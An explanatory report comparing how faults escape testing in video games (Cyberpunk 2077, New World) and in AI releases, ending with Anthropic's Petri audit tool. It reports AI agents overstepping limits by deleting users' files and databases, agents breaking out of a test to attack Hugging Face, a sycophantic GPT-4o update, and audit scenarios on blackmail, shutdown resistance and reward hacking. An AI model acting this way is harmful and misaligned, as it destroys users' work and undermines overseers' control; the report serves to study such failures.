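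In January 2021 co-founder Marcin Iwiński apologized in a video, and the company published answers to common questions, which GameBanshee's *Cyberpunk 2077* reproduces. Asked whether it had tested the older consoles, CD Projekt said it had, but that "our testing did not show many of the crashes you experienced". Two other sources give broader versions of the claim. Game Developer quotes Iwiński as saying that testing missed many of the "issues" players had, and TheGamer quotes the video as saying that it missed "a big part" of them. The narrower claim, about crashes, is easier to believe, because a crash may need hours of play and a particular chain of events, while anyone who plays on a slow console will notice a low frame rate within minutes.

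Developers of Cyberpunk 2077 told Bloomberg that testing had found many of the common problems but that they had no time to fix them. Bloomberg interviewed more than 20 current and former employees, most of them anonymously. Both sides had reason to present themselves favorably, since the developers had their work to defend and CD Projekt was facing a lawsuit from investors who claimed it had misled them.

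The company's own earlier statements support the developers on the main point, which is that it knew about at least some faults before the launch. On an October call about the third delay, CD Projekt (2020) said that the team was still facing bugs and quality problems that it couldn't fix by the planned date of November 19. On another call, four days after the launch, joint chief executive Adam Kiciński said that the board had "ignored the signals" that the older consoles needed more time (CD Projekt, 2020).

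Both accounts can be true. Suppose the game had 1,000 faults at launch, 600 of them in the bug database and 400 that nobody had reported. The company could truthfully say that testing had missed many faults, and the developers that they had known about many. Neither side has said how large each group was.

### How the three routes combined

Some conditions before launch would have made faults harder to find. During the pandemic, CD Projekt's staff worked from home, mostly without the special consoles that developers use for testing. Bloomberg reports that most of them played the game on their home computers, so not everyone could see how it ran on older consoles. Outside companies had fewer testers available because those testers could work only in test centers. Kiciński didn't consider this a major cause. In October he had said that the team should have had playable versions of the game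 earlier.

The company was also preparing nine versions of the game for different machines. A one-hour test takes nine hours to run on all nine. A team that skips the older consoles saves much of that time, but it has no test results to show how the game runs on them.

The neglect of the older consoles looks more like the second route. Board member Michał Nowakowski said in December that the board had looked mainly at PCs and newer consoles and "definitely did not spend enough time" on the older ones. Some engineers had thought the game was too complex for seven-year-old machines, but according to Bloomberg, managers dismissed their concerns because the company had managed to release its previous game, *The Witcher 3*. External tests also showed clear performance problems. An automated agent could have measured the frame rate on every street in the city, but the board would still have had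 to act on the results.

The board members disagreed about how much pressure they had felt to release the game. Kiciński said that after three delays they had been "too focused on releasing the game", while Nowakowski said on the same call that they had felt only the normal pressure of any release. Bloomberg's account fits Kiciński's better. Developers said everyone at the studio knew the game needed more time, and that they were still finding major bugs when managers announced in October that it was ready to go onto discs.

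CD Projekt was counting on a release-day update to repair the remaining faults, and Sony and Microsoft seem to have counted on it too. Both had certified the game for their older consoles by October. When a caller asked in December how it had passed, Nowakowski said he could "only assume" that they had trusted the company to fix things by release. If he was right, certification depended partly on the console makers' confidence in a future update, which made it a weaker outside check.

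Good results from one kind of test may also have made the board too confident about another. When a caller in October asked for feedback from testing, Nowakowski replied that people who had finished the game said it was unlike anything they had played. Their reaction was useful evidence about the story and the city, but not about how often the game would crash on a PlayStation 4, especially if the test players were using faster machines.

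CD Projekt has promised to test the quality of its next games "from the very beginning", according to Gamepressure's *CD Projekt Wants to Avoid Mistake With Cyberpunk 2077*. Early testing helps with all three routes because it leaves time to fix the defects found, though it would not have stopped a board from ignoring the results.

### Copied gold in New World

Amazon Games released *New World*, an online role-playing game, in late September 2021. Players earn gold and trade with one another, so anyone who can copy gold can drive up prices for everybody else. A bug that duplicates money or items is called a dupe. The game's director, Scot Lane, told Caldwell (2021) in *We had alarms going off* that before launch "we were nervous about stability and crashes, moreso than exploits and dupes."

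A team is already ranking faults when it chooses what to test for, before it has found any. A team that fears crashes will spend its testing time on them and later have no reports of duplicated gold to rank. In the database, faults the team never looked for would look the same as faults that a thorough search had missed.

The first of these bugs that autumn came with character transfers between servers, a feature Amazon added about a month after release. PC Gamer's *Amazon will ban New World players exploiting gold duplication bug* reports that some transfers failed with the error "Character_Persist_Failure". Affected players could give gold to someone, log off, and have the gold again when they came back.

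The error's name suggests that the game had stopped saving those characters. Suppose a player with 1,000 gold gives it all to a friend who has none. The game saves the friend's new total but not the giver's. When the giver logs back in, the game loads the old total of 1,000, and the two players have 2,000 gold between them.

An oracle for this fault is easy to write. Trading moves gold without creating any, so the players' combined total should be the same before and after a trade. Triggering the fault is harder. An ordinary trade would pass, so a tester would have to interrupt trades on purpose. With four ways to transfer gold, five moments when the connection could fail, and either the sender or the receiver losing connection, there would be 40 cases to check, few enough to run on every new version.

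Amazon turned off server transfers less than 24 hours after introducing them. On November 1, according to Dexerto's *New World ban waves hit*, another exploit forced it to halt "all forms of wealth transfer between players", in the words of a forum notice quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns off all "wealth transfers" to stop gold duplication exploit*. Players could no longer send gold, use their guild's treasury, visit the trading post or trade with each other directly.

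This exploit apparently involved packet manipulation, according to RPG Site's *New World's wealth transfer options are still disabled due to exploits*. A packet is a message that the player's copy of the game sends to Amazon's servers, and a cheater can alter it or send one that the normal game never sends. A testing agent that only presses buttons can't find this kind of fault. It would have to attack the server directly, as a security tester does.

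### The exploit that the repair created

Several hours after the halt, Amazon learned of another way to copy gold. SlashGear's *Amazon's New World Just Had A Dire 24 Hours* reports that this method worked only because of the restrictions Amazon had just imposed.

An emergency switch that halts transfers can create a new defect if other parts of the game assume that transfers work. For example, a purchase might take 500 gold from the player, send it to a treasury, and refund the player if the treasury doesn't receive it. If the switch blocks the first two steps but not the refund, each attempted purchase gives the player 500 free gold. Months of testing the normal game would not reveal this defect, because all three steps work correctly there.

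Each of the four kinds of transfer can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Normal play uses only the combination with everything on, and Amazon suddenly moved every player to the one with everything off. A studio that expects to use such a switch in an emergency can test that state beforehand by running the same 40 cases with transfers disabled.

Update 1.0.5 fixed the bug that the halt had created, according to TechRaptor. Later in November, players found a way to duplicate trophies, which they could sell for gold, and Amazon stopped all transfers again. Kicevski (2021), in *Amazon Games shuts down New World's economy*, reported this second halt on November 15, two weeks after the first.

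Amazon limited some of the damage. Lane told Caldwell that alarms had alerted the team to the first gold-copying bug, and that players' posts on forums and Reddit then confirmed it. Because the servers logged every transaction, Amazon could trace copied gold, remove it and ban players who had exploited the bug on purpose. Caldwell writes that illegitimate gold never overwhelmed the markets. The alarms in effect served as a test oracle after release. They could detect a fault that no tester had thought of, but only once somebody was using it. Amazon's response also left every honest player unable to trade.

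Lane said that, given another chance, he would "find more ways to test for and protect against" such faults. He didn't say whether anyone had reported one before launch, so it is hard to tell which of the first two routes applies here. MMOHuts' *Former Amazon Games devs say New World was pushed to launch* summarizes a report in which former developers say managers released the game too early. That would point to the third route for some of the game's problems, but the summary doesn't link any particular exploit to that decision.

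Amazon doesn't appear to have published its own post-mortem of *New World*, even though it is closing the game. ScreenHub's *Amazon's New World MMO will be shuttered in January 2027* reports that Amazon made large cuts to its games division in October 2025 and will take the game offline on January 31, 2027. David McKenzie, the game's former lead world designer, answered players' questions on Reddit in March 2026. Mein-MMO's *Die Macher von Rust wollen New World immer noch kaufen* reports his answer about whether another company could buy the game.

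### What studios fix after release

Two famous launches can't show which faults usually reach players. Update notes, the lists of changes that studios publish with each new version, give a broader picture.

*Studying the Urgent Updates of Popular Games on the Steam Platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2017) examined the 50 most popular games in January 2016 on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. It counted an update as urgent if the studio called it a hotfix, released it on the same day as the previous update, or released it much earlier than its usual schedule. Forty of the 50 games had urgent updates. The other ten had too few updates of any kind to judge what was unusual.

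The team then read 357 notes from urgent updates and recorded the reasons for each update. Features that didn't work were the most common reason, at 64%, and crashes and visual faults were also frequent. In 36% of the notes, the studio had changed the game's rules to close a loophole (23%), adjust how the game played (25%), or both. Lin and colleagues say urgent updates mostly repair something the previous update broke. Amazon's halt similarly opened a new exploit.

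For *We'll Fix It in Post*, Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) collected up to a year of update notes for each of the 30 most-played games on Steam in June 2020. They sorted 12,122 bug fixes from 723 updates into 20 types, an average of about 17 fixes per update. The number of updates per game ranged from 98 for the online shooter *Warframe* to one for a version of *Skyrim*.

The most common defects were wrong or missing information, such as a number on the screen that doesn't match the rules. Faulty graphics came second, and faults in what the player could or couldn't do came third. Truelove and colleagues suggest that automated tests might be good at catching the first two types, because they mostly don't depend on the player's actions. But an agent that plays to win may ignore the display. In the NetEase tower-defense game, only the agent that acted at random exposed the incorrectly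 displayed attack strength.

Crashes were less common but more urgent. Of 580 crash fixes, 219 (38%) came in urgent updates, the highest share for any type. Crashes also returned most often after a fix. To find faults that came back, the researchers compared the wording of fixes across a game's updates and checked close matches by hand. Identical wording didn't always show that a fault had returned. For example, five updates to *ARK: Survival Evolved* listed "fixed a server crash" without further detail, which could mean one recurring crash or five different ones.

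The evidence on exploits is harder to interpret. Exploits were among the three rarest types in the notes and had the smallest share of fixes in urgent updates. Yet when Truelove and colleagues surveyed 47 developers on which types could badly harm a game, exploits drew the third-strongest agreement. The earlier finding that 23% of urgent updates closed a loophole also suggests that exploits matter. That figure differs from the share in the notes partly because Lin and colleagues counted whole updates and used a broader category that included oddities in combat rules. Studios may also repair exploits quietly, since a clear description would teach players how to use them on any server that hasn't updated yet.

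The developers' explanations for persistent bugs cover all three routes. One called it "combinatorially impossible" to test every sequence of actions in every context. Another said that teams leave on-screen information until last because they prioritize the game's mechanics. A third said that whether old bugs returned depended on "whether management allows us the time for testing". The sample is small, and many respondents had contributed to public game projects on GitHub, so the answers can't show how often each route occurs.

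### Measuring how much escapes

Update notes can't show what share of faults escaped, because they leave out everything the studio fixed before release, along with faults that it never fixed or fixed without mentioning. Some of the faults also arrived later with new features, as the first gold bug in *New World* did. To measure the share, a studio would calculate

escape rate = faults found after release / all faults found

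If testers find 900 faults in a game and players then find another 100, the escape rate is 10%. The accounts described so far of testing agents at EA, King, Riot Games, Square Enix and Capcom don't include an escape rate, so they can't show whether the agents reduced the number of faults that players encountered.

Even a published escape rate could mislead. If the same studio ran an agent that reported 1,000 spelling mistakes before release, its rate would fall from 10% to 5%, although players would still meet the same 100 faults. The rate also rises as more people play, because they find more of the existing faults. A fair comparison would count only faults above a set severity, over a fixed period such as the first three months after release.

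### What 10,000 clean runs can prove

Even if a perfect oracle flagged every defect that occurred during testing and the studio fixed them all, some defects would still reach players, because players play far more than testers do. *Cyberpunk 2077* sold 13 million copies in its first ten days. If each copy were played for just one hour, a team of 500 full-time testers would need about 13 years to match that playtime.

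Suppose an agent plays a game n times and nothing goes wrong. If each run has a probability p of failing, and no run affects another, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)^n

A clean result becomes less likely as p increases. The 95% confidence upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. For large n, that value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

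After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If players' sessions resemble the agent's runs, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 300 failures in a million sessions. The test shows only that a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

For example, if a crash happens once in 100,000 sessions, an agent has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 runs without seeing it. In 13 million sessions, players would see it about 130 times. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million sessions would take 3 million runs without a failure. At $0.69 each, the median for Riot's cheapest agent, those runs would cost about $2 million.

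The limit also depends on the oracle. If it detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles, and 10,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with as many as 600 failures per million sessions. Clean runs are no evidence against faults that the oracle can't detect at all.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Most test campaigns do find faults, and then the question is how likely the next run is to reveal another kind. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers it with a very simple formula:

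chance that the next run reveals a new type = types seen exactly once / number of runs

Unlike capture-recapture, this method needs only one set of runs. It works because the tester nearly missed the faults it saw only once. If an agent keeps meeting the same five faults, there is probably little else that it would meet often. If half of the faults it has met appeared only once, there are probably others like them that haven't appeared yet.

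Suppose a game has 100 faults, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being triggered in any run. In 10,000 runs, an agent would find about 63 of them on average, including 37 that it sees exactly once. The formula therefore gives a 37 in 10,000, or 0.37%, chance that the next run will trigger a new fault. This is correct because the agent has missed about 37 faults, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in that run. In a million sessions, players would encounter faults the agent had missed about 3,700 times.

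The formula is practical because the tester doesn't need to know that the game has 100 faults. It estimates the chance that a run will reveal an undiscovered fault, but not how many such faults remain. The same 0.37% could come from 3,700 undiscovered faults that each appear once in a million runs.

Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery". For decades, ecologists had estimated how many species their surveys missed. In Böhme's version, each test is like catching one animal, and a species can be any category the tester chooses, such as a type of fault or a path through the program.

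The Good-Turing estimate helps when testing has found no faults. Counting faults would then put the chance of an error at zero, which is far too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate can instead give an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error. The tester counts ordinary behaviors as species too. The first error would be a new species, so it can't be more likely than a new species of any kind.

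For a game, the species could be the routes that an agent takes through a quest. If 10,000 runs produce no errors but 50 routes appear only once, the chance that the next run takes a new route is about 0.5%. An error that occurs only on new routes can't be more likely than that. An error on a familiar route wouldn't count as a new species unless the tester had defined species in more detail, for instance by including what the player was carrying. As with coverage, the result depends on what the tester decides to count. The 3/n limit on the error rate is much lower, at 0.03%, but the 0.5% shows that the agent is still finding new routes through the quest.

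### Why searching agents break both estimates

Both methods assume that every run is an independent sample from the same range of behavior. To apply the results to players, a studio also has to assume that players behave much like the tester in those runs. Random play can satisfy the first assumption, but it rarely resembles how people play. Most of the agents in this report violate the first assumption because they use earlier runs to decide what to do next.

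If an agent settles on one safe route, 10,000 clean runs are close to one run repeated 10,000 times, and the 3/n limit doesn't apply to the rest of the game. Repeated behavior also makes the Good-Turing estimate misleading. In the 20 ordinary training runs on the *NHL 26* goalie, both shots appeared more than once, so the estimated chance of a new one was 0/20. That may have been nearly right for another ordinary run, but it was useless for predicting what a different search would find. RAID later found 19 strategies against the same goalie.

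RAID distorts the estimate in the other direction. It gives no reward for a strategy already on its list, so each success tends to be new. After ten rounds of the longer experiment, it had found ten strategies, each seen once, and the formula would have given a 100% chance of finding a new one in the next round. The remaining 20 rounds produced nine new ones. Agents rewarded for visiting new places have a similar problem, because they avoid the repeat visits that the formula needs.

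A studio can avoid some of this by separating the search for faults from the measurement. It would first let agents search by any method, then repair the faults they found. Next, it would stop all learning and have agents that imitate real players, like King's, play new runs on the repaired game. The 3/n limit would apply to these new runs, to the extent that the agents play like real players. If a new run reveals a fault, the studio has to repair it and restart the count, because the earlier runs were on a different version of the game.

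Even this wouldn't work well for exploits, because players learn from one another. A crash that affects one session in 100,000 will probably stay that rare. But if one player in 100,000 discovers a way to copy gold, five people will find it in a game with 500,000 players. If one of them posts the method on Reddit and 1% of the players try it, 5,000 people will be copying gold.

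## AI releases that passed their tests and then failed

After a release fails, AI developers sometimes publish a post-mortem explaining why. The best ones list the tests the release passed and the doubts staff had raised, which games companies rarely disclose. These details make it easier to tell whether nobody had found the fault, someone had found it but given it low priority, or the company knew it was serious and released the system anyway.

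### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

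OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also tested the combined model, as it does before every launch, but those tests didn't check for the right things.

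| Check before launch | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed sets of test questions on math, coding, personality and other subjects | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers talking with the model | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed |

The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because OpenAI judges these trials by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that flatters people may do well on all of them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to help train the model, so the training shared this weakness.

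A larger trial wouldn't have solved this. Suppose 55% of people prefer the new, flattering version. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 0.3 with 100,000. The larger trial leaves less doubt that people prefer the new version, but it still doesn't show why.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers working on related problems, but it hadn't turned that work into a test for new releases. In one such test, a tester could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's. The tester wouldn't need to know whether the plan was good, because a big difference between the two verdicts would be suspicious regardless.

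The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some worried about the model's changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite good results in other tests. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

This fits the category of faults that someone found but the company ranked low. However, "slightly off" is much vaguer than Buddy's tickets, which state the expected and observed behavior. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, and more time would have made little difference because the company thought the update was ready.

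It's harder to judge whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The more often they did, the less this warning should have counted.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try models early, much as Rare does with its Insider Programme.

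These details come from OpenAI's second post-mortem. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said little about testing. Willison (2025), a programmer, called the first account "relatively thin" in his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI has since begun testing models on past ChatGPT conversations. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later family of models, describes having the new model rewrite the last answer in each conversation. A program then labels the answers that break OpenAI's content rules. From the results, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.2.

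Like King's use of real players' moves, this method takes its test cases from normal use. But the published forecasts cover banned content, not flattery. Replacing one answer also can't show how a person would respond to weeks of agreement.

### Faults in the servers behind Claude

A model can pass every test and still give bad answers if the systems that run it have faults. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025 and worsened the answers from its Claude models.

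The first bug sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

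Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third was in the software that picks each token. It used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and sometimes dropped the most probable one. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. In August they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

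Anthropic's tests didn't capture the decline that users reported. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another is probably that too few requests went to the wrong server to change test scores much. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, but only 60% of those that go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions go there, the score falls by 0.16 percentage points, far less than the margin of error of about 2.5 points. The test would need roughly 240,000 questions to bring the margin down to 0.16. Even at the August 31 peak in misrouting, the score would fall by only 3.2 points.

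The fault also affected people unevenly, which the average didn't show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 800 of the 100,000 requests go to the wrong server. If those 800 are spread at random, about 55% of users will get at least one. If the same people keep getting the wrong server, as few as eight could receive all 800, and they would find the model unusable while everyone else thought it was fine.

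The reports were also confusing because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through Amazon and Google as well as directly. On Amazon's service, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults didn't occur on either company's service. Other engineers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). CD Projekt faced a similar problem with nine versions of *Cyberpunk 2077*.

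Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to that day's server change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback. Amazon could trace copied gold in *New World* because it logged every transaction, but an AI company may have good reasons not to let its staff search private conversations the same way.

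Nobody seems to have found these faults before they reached users. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. The last change matters most for the routing fault, because testing a correctly configured server directly can't show that customers' requests are going to a different one.

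### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline in quality to three changes in the software around the model. The service that other companies use to build on Claude was unaffected, so the earlier faults had not returned.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Evidence before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much faster answers |
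| Deleting old reasoning after a break | March 26 to April 10 | Reviews and tests missed a bug |
| Strict word limits | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of testing showed no decline |

Anthropic knew that less reasoning would make the agent somewhat less capable, but judged the loss acceptable because the agent would answer faster. The setting worked as intended, but users disagreed with the tradeoff, so this was closer to a balance failure than a bug. It belongs with the faults that someone found but gave a low priority.

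The tests missed the deletion bug. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

To catch this, a test would have to simulate an hour's break, continue for several turns and check whether the newer reasoning was still there. A test that stopped after the first turn would pass, because deleting the old reasoning at that point was correct. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. CD Projekt's internal play of *Cyberpunk 2077*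 had a similar gap, because staff played mostly on their home computers.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the company already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the models raised.

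The word limits were instructions for the agent to write at most 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. After users complained, Anthropic removed the agent's instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic could therefore have detected the fault with tests it was able to run, but it hadn't included them in its checks before release. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions.

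### Agents that deleted users' files

A coding agent with permission to delete files can destroy years of work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on July 9, 2026, includes a test of whether the model can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but trained this one to be careful without them.

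Within days, users reported lost files. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, dates the incident to July 10. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the investor Matt Shumer says he lost almost all the files on his Mac. Another user's screenshot showed the model's report that it had cleared a database by running destructive tests.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained the most common cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. On many computers, the $HOME setting holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point it at a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real folder by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the new setting applied to one command but not to the later cleanup command.

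Sottiaux said it happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off both the sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, and an automatic review of risky actions.

A simple oracle can detect this fault by listing the files outside the project before a task and checking that they are still there afterwards. The test in the system card checked only whether the agent overwrote changes that testers had placed in the task, so an agent could do well on it and still delete a personal folder.

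The fault may also have been too rare for a small test to reveal. OpenAI mentioned only a "handful" of reports and, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, said such incidents happen "extremely rarely", but neither phrase gives a rate.

OpenAI knew about the broader tendency. Its system card says that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, but that this remained uncommon. There had also been earlier signs in Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which investigated an older model, noted that the agent sometimes deleted and re-created files when an edit failed. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of GPT-5.4 describes losing 700 gigabytes after asking the agent to delete unnecessary files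 from one project.

OpenAI therefore knew about the general tendency and judged it small enough to go ahead with the release. Nobody appears to have found the specific mistake with $HOME beforehand, since the earlier deletions seem to have had other causes. But those deletions were a good reason to test for deletions outside the project.

OpenAI said it would update the agent's instructions, steer users toward safer settings and add safeguards to the software around the model. Techzine reports that OpenAI also promised a full post-mortem within days. Codex was still running the July version of the model on August 6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), so any repairs by then must have been outside the model. On August 20, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

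Other companies have responded to such failures by limiting the damage an agent can do. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, which hosted the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

An AI agent deleted a company's entire database on Railway. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs sending the same command got no such delay. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to programs. A test of whether the command worked would have passed, because the command was meant to delete data. Railway explained its own part in the failure but not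 why the agent sent the command.

In July 2025, an agent from the software-tools company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then separated live databases from those used in development and improved its tools for restoring data. Once installed, such measures help even when testers have missed the fault. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a Claude agent asked to renumber pages had accidentally deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

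### What the post-mortems leave out

None of these companies has admitted to releasing a product with a fault it knew was serious in order to meet a deadline, but the lack of an admission is weak evidence that this never happens. The claim that CD Projekt did so with *Cyberpunk 2077* came mainly from anonymous developers, not from the company's public apology. The AI post-mortems are more detailed than that apology, but they too give only the company's side.

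They also leave out most of the numbers needed to judge the testing. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part in the GPT-4o trial, how many expert testers had doubts or how many users received the flattering version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but not all of them used it during those few days. Anthropic's 2025 account gives percentages of requests and users but no totals, and its 2026 account doesn't even give the percentage of users affected. Neither company reports how many times it ran the tests that missed the faults, so readers can't calculate what fault rates a clean result should have ruled out.

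Statements made during an incident can be even vaguer. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's running incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), said the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The post-mortem eight days later reported that the share had peaked at 16%. After the Claude Code failures, LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers needed information while the problem was happening, not weeks later. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated the post-mortem but didn't trust that Anthropic had fixed everything.

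Companies also choose which failures to explain. Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't "typically share this level of technical detail" about its infrastructure (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*). The GPT-4o and Claude failures had all drawn public complaints before the companies explained them. A fault that users can't easily notice, such as slightly worse advice on a subject they don't know well, is less likely to lead to complaints or a post-mortem.

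*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security software, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Developers have explained only a few of these in detail, and those few aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often each kind of fault gets past testing.

Outside investigators could correct some of this if they can choose what to examine. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the two organizations' report is 91 pages long, but OpenAI asked them to examine only a single week of events.

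## Automated audits of AI agents before release

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Testing a model's behavior can take a lot of work, because someone has to invent a situation, write the emails, documents and software tools that make it believable, run the model and read what it did. In an automated audit, other language models do most of this work.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

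### How Petri works

A Petri audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes seed instructions, which describe a situation to explore in ordinary words. They might ask whether a model that watches over a company's email would use blackmail to protect its goals.
2. An auditor model plans the test and plays every part except that of the target, the model under test. It writes the target's standing instructions, sends messages as the user, invents tools and makes up the results when the target uses them.
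3. A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores the target from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores, then revise the seed instructions and try again.

The auditor can also rewind the conversation and send a different message. For example, if the target ignores the news that the company will replace it, the auditor can go back two messages, add an email that reveals a manager's secret, and see whether the target uses the secret. Rewinding serves much the same purpose as the restart rule for EA's curious agents, which let a new run begin from a place an earlier run had struggled to reach.

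A game tester usually acts on a running copy of the game, but Petri's auditor invents the target's environment as it goes. The auditor's mistakes can therefore look like faults in the target. If the auditor describes a file that contradicts an earlier email, the target may give a strange answer it would never give with real files. Riot's Buddy had a milder form of this problem when it filed tickets about faults in its own tools.

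### What the first study found

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions covering faults such as deception, sycophancy, encouraging a user's delusions, resisting shutdown and reward hacking (meeting a task's literal requirements but not its intent). The models' overall scores for misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

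Anthropic made both Petri and the model that did best on it, Sonnet 4.5, and it says that the model's habit of speculating about whether it was being tested complicates the comparison. Anthropic has since given Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in seed instructions.

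The individual transcripts were probably more useful than the ranking. In several, a model working inside a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files and tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic then changed one detail of the scenario at a time. Models tried to report wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and less often when the company's leaders weren't involved or the wrongdoing was milder. But some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

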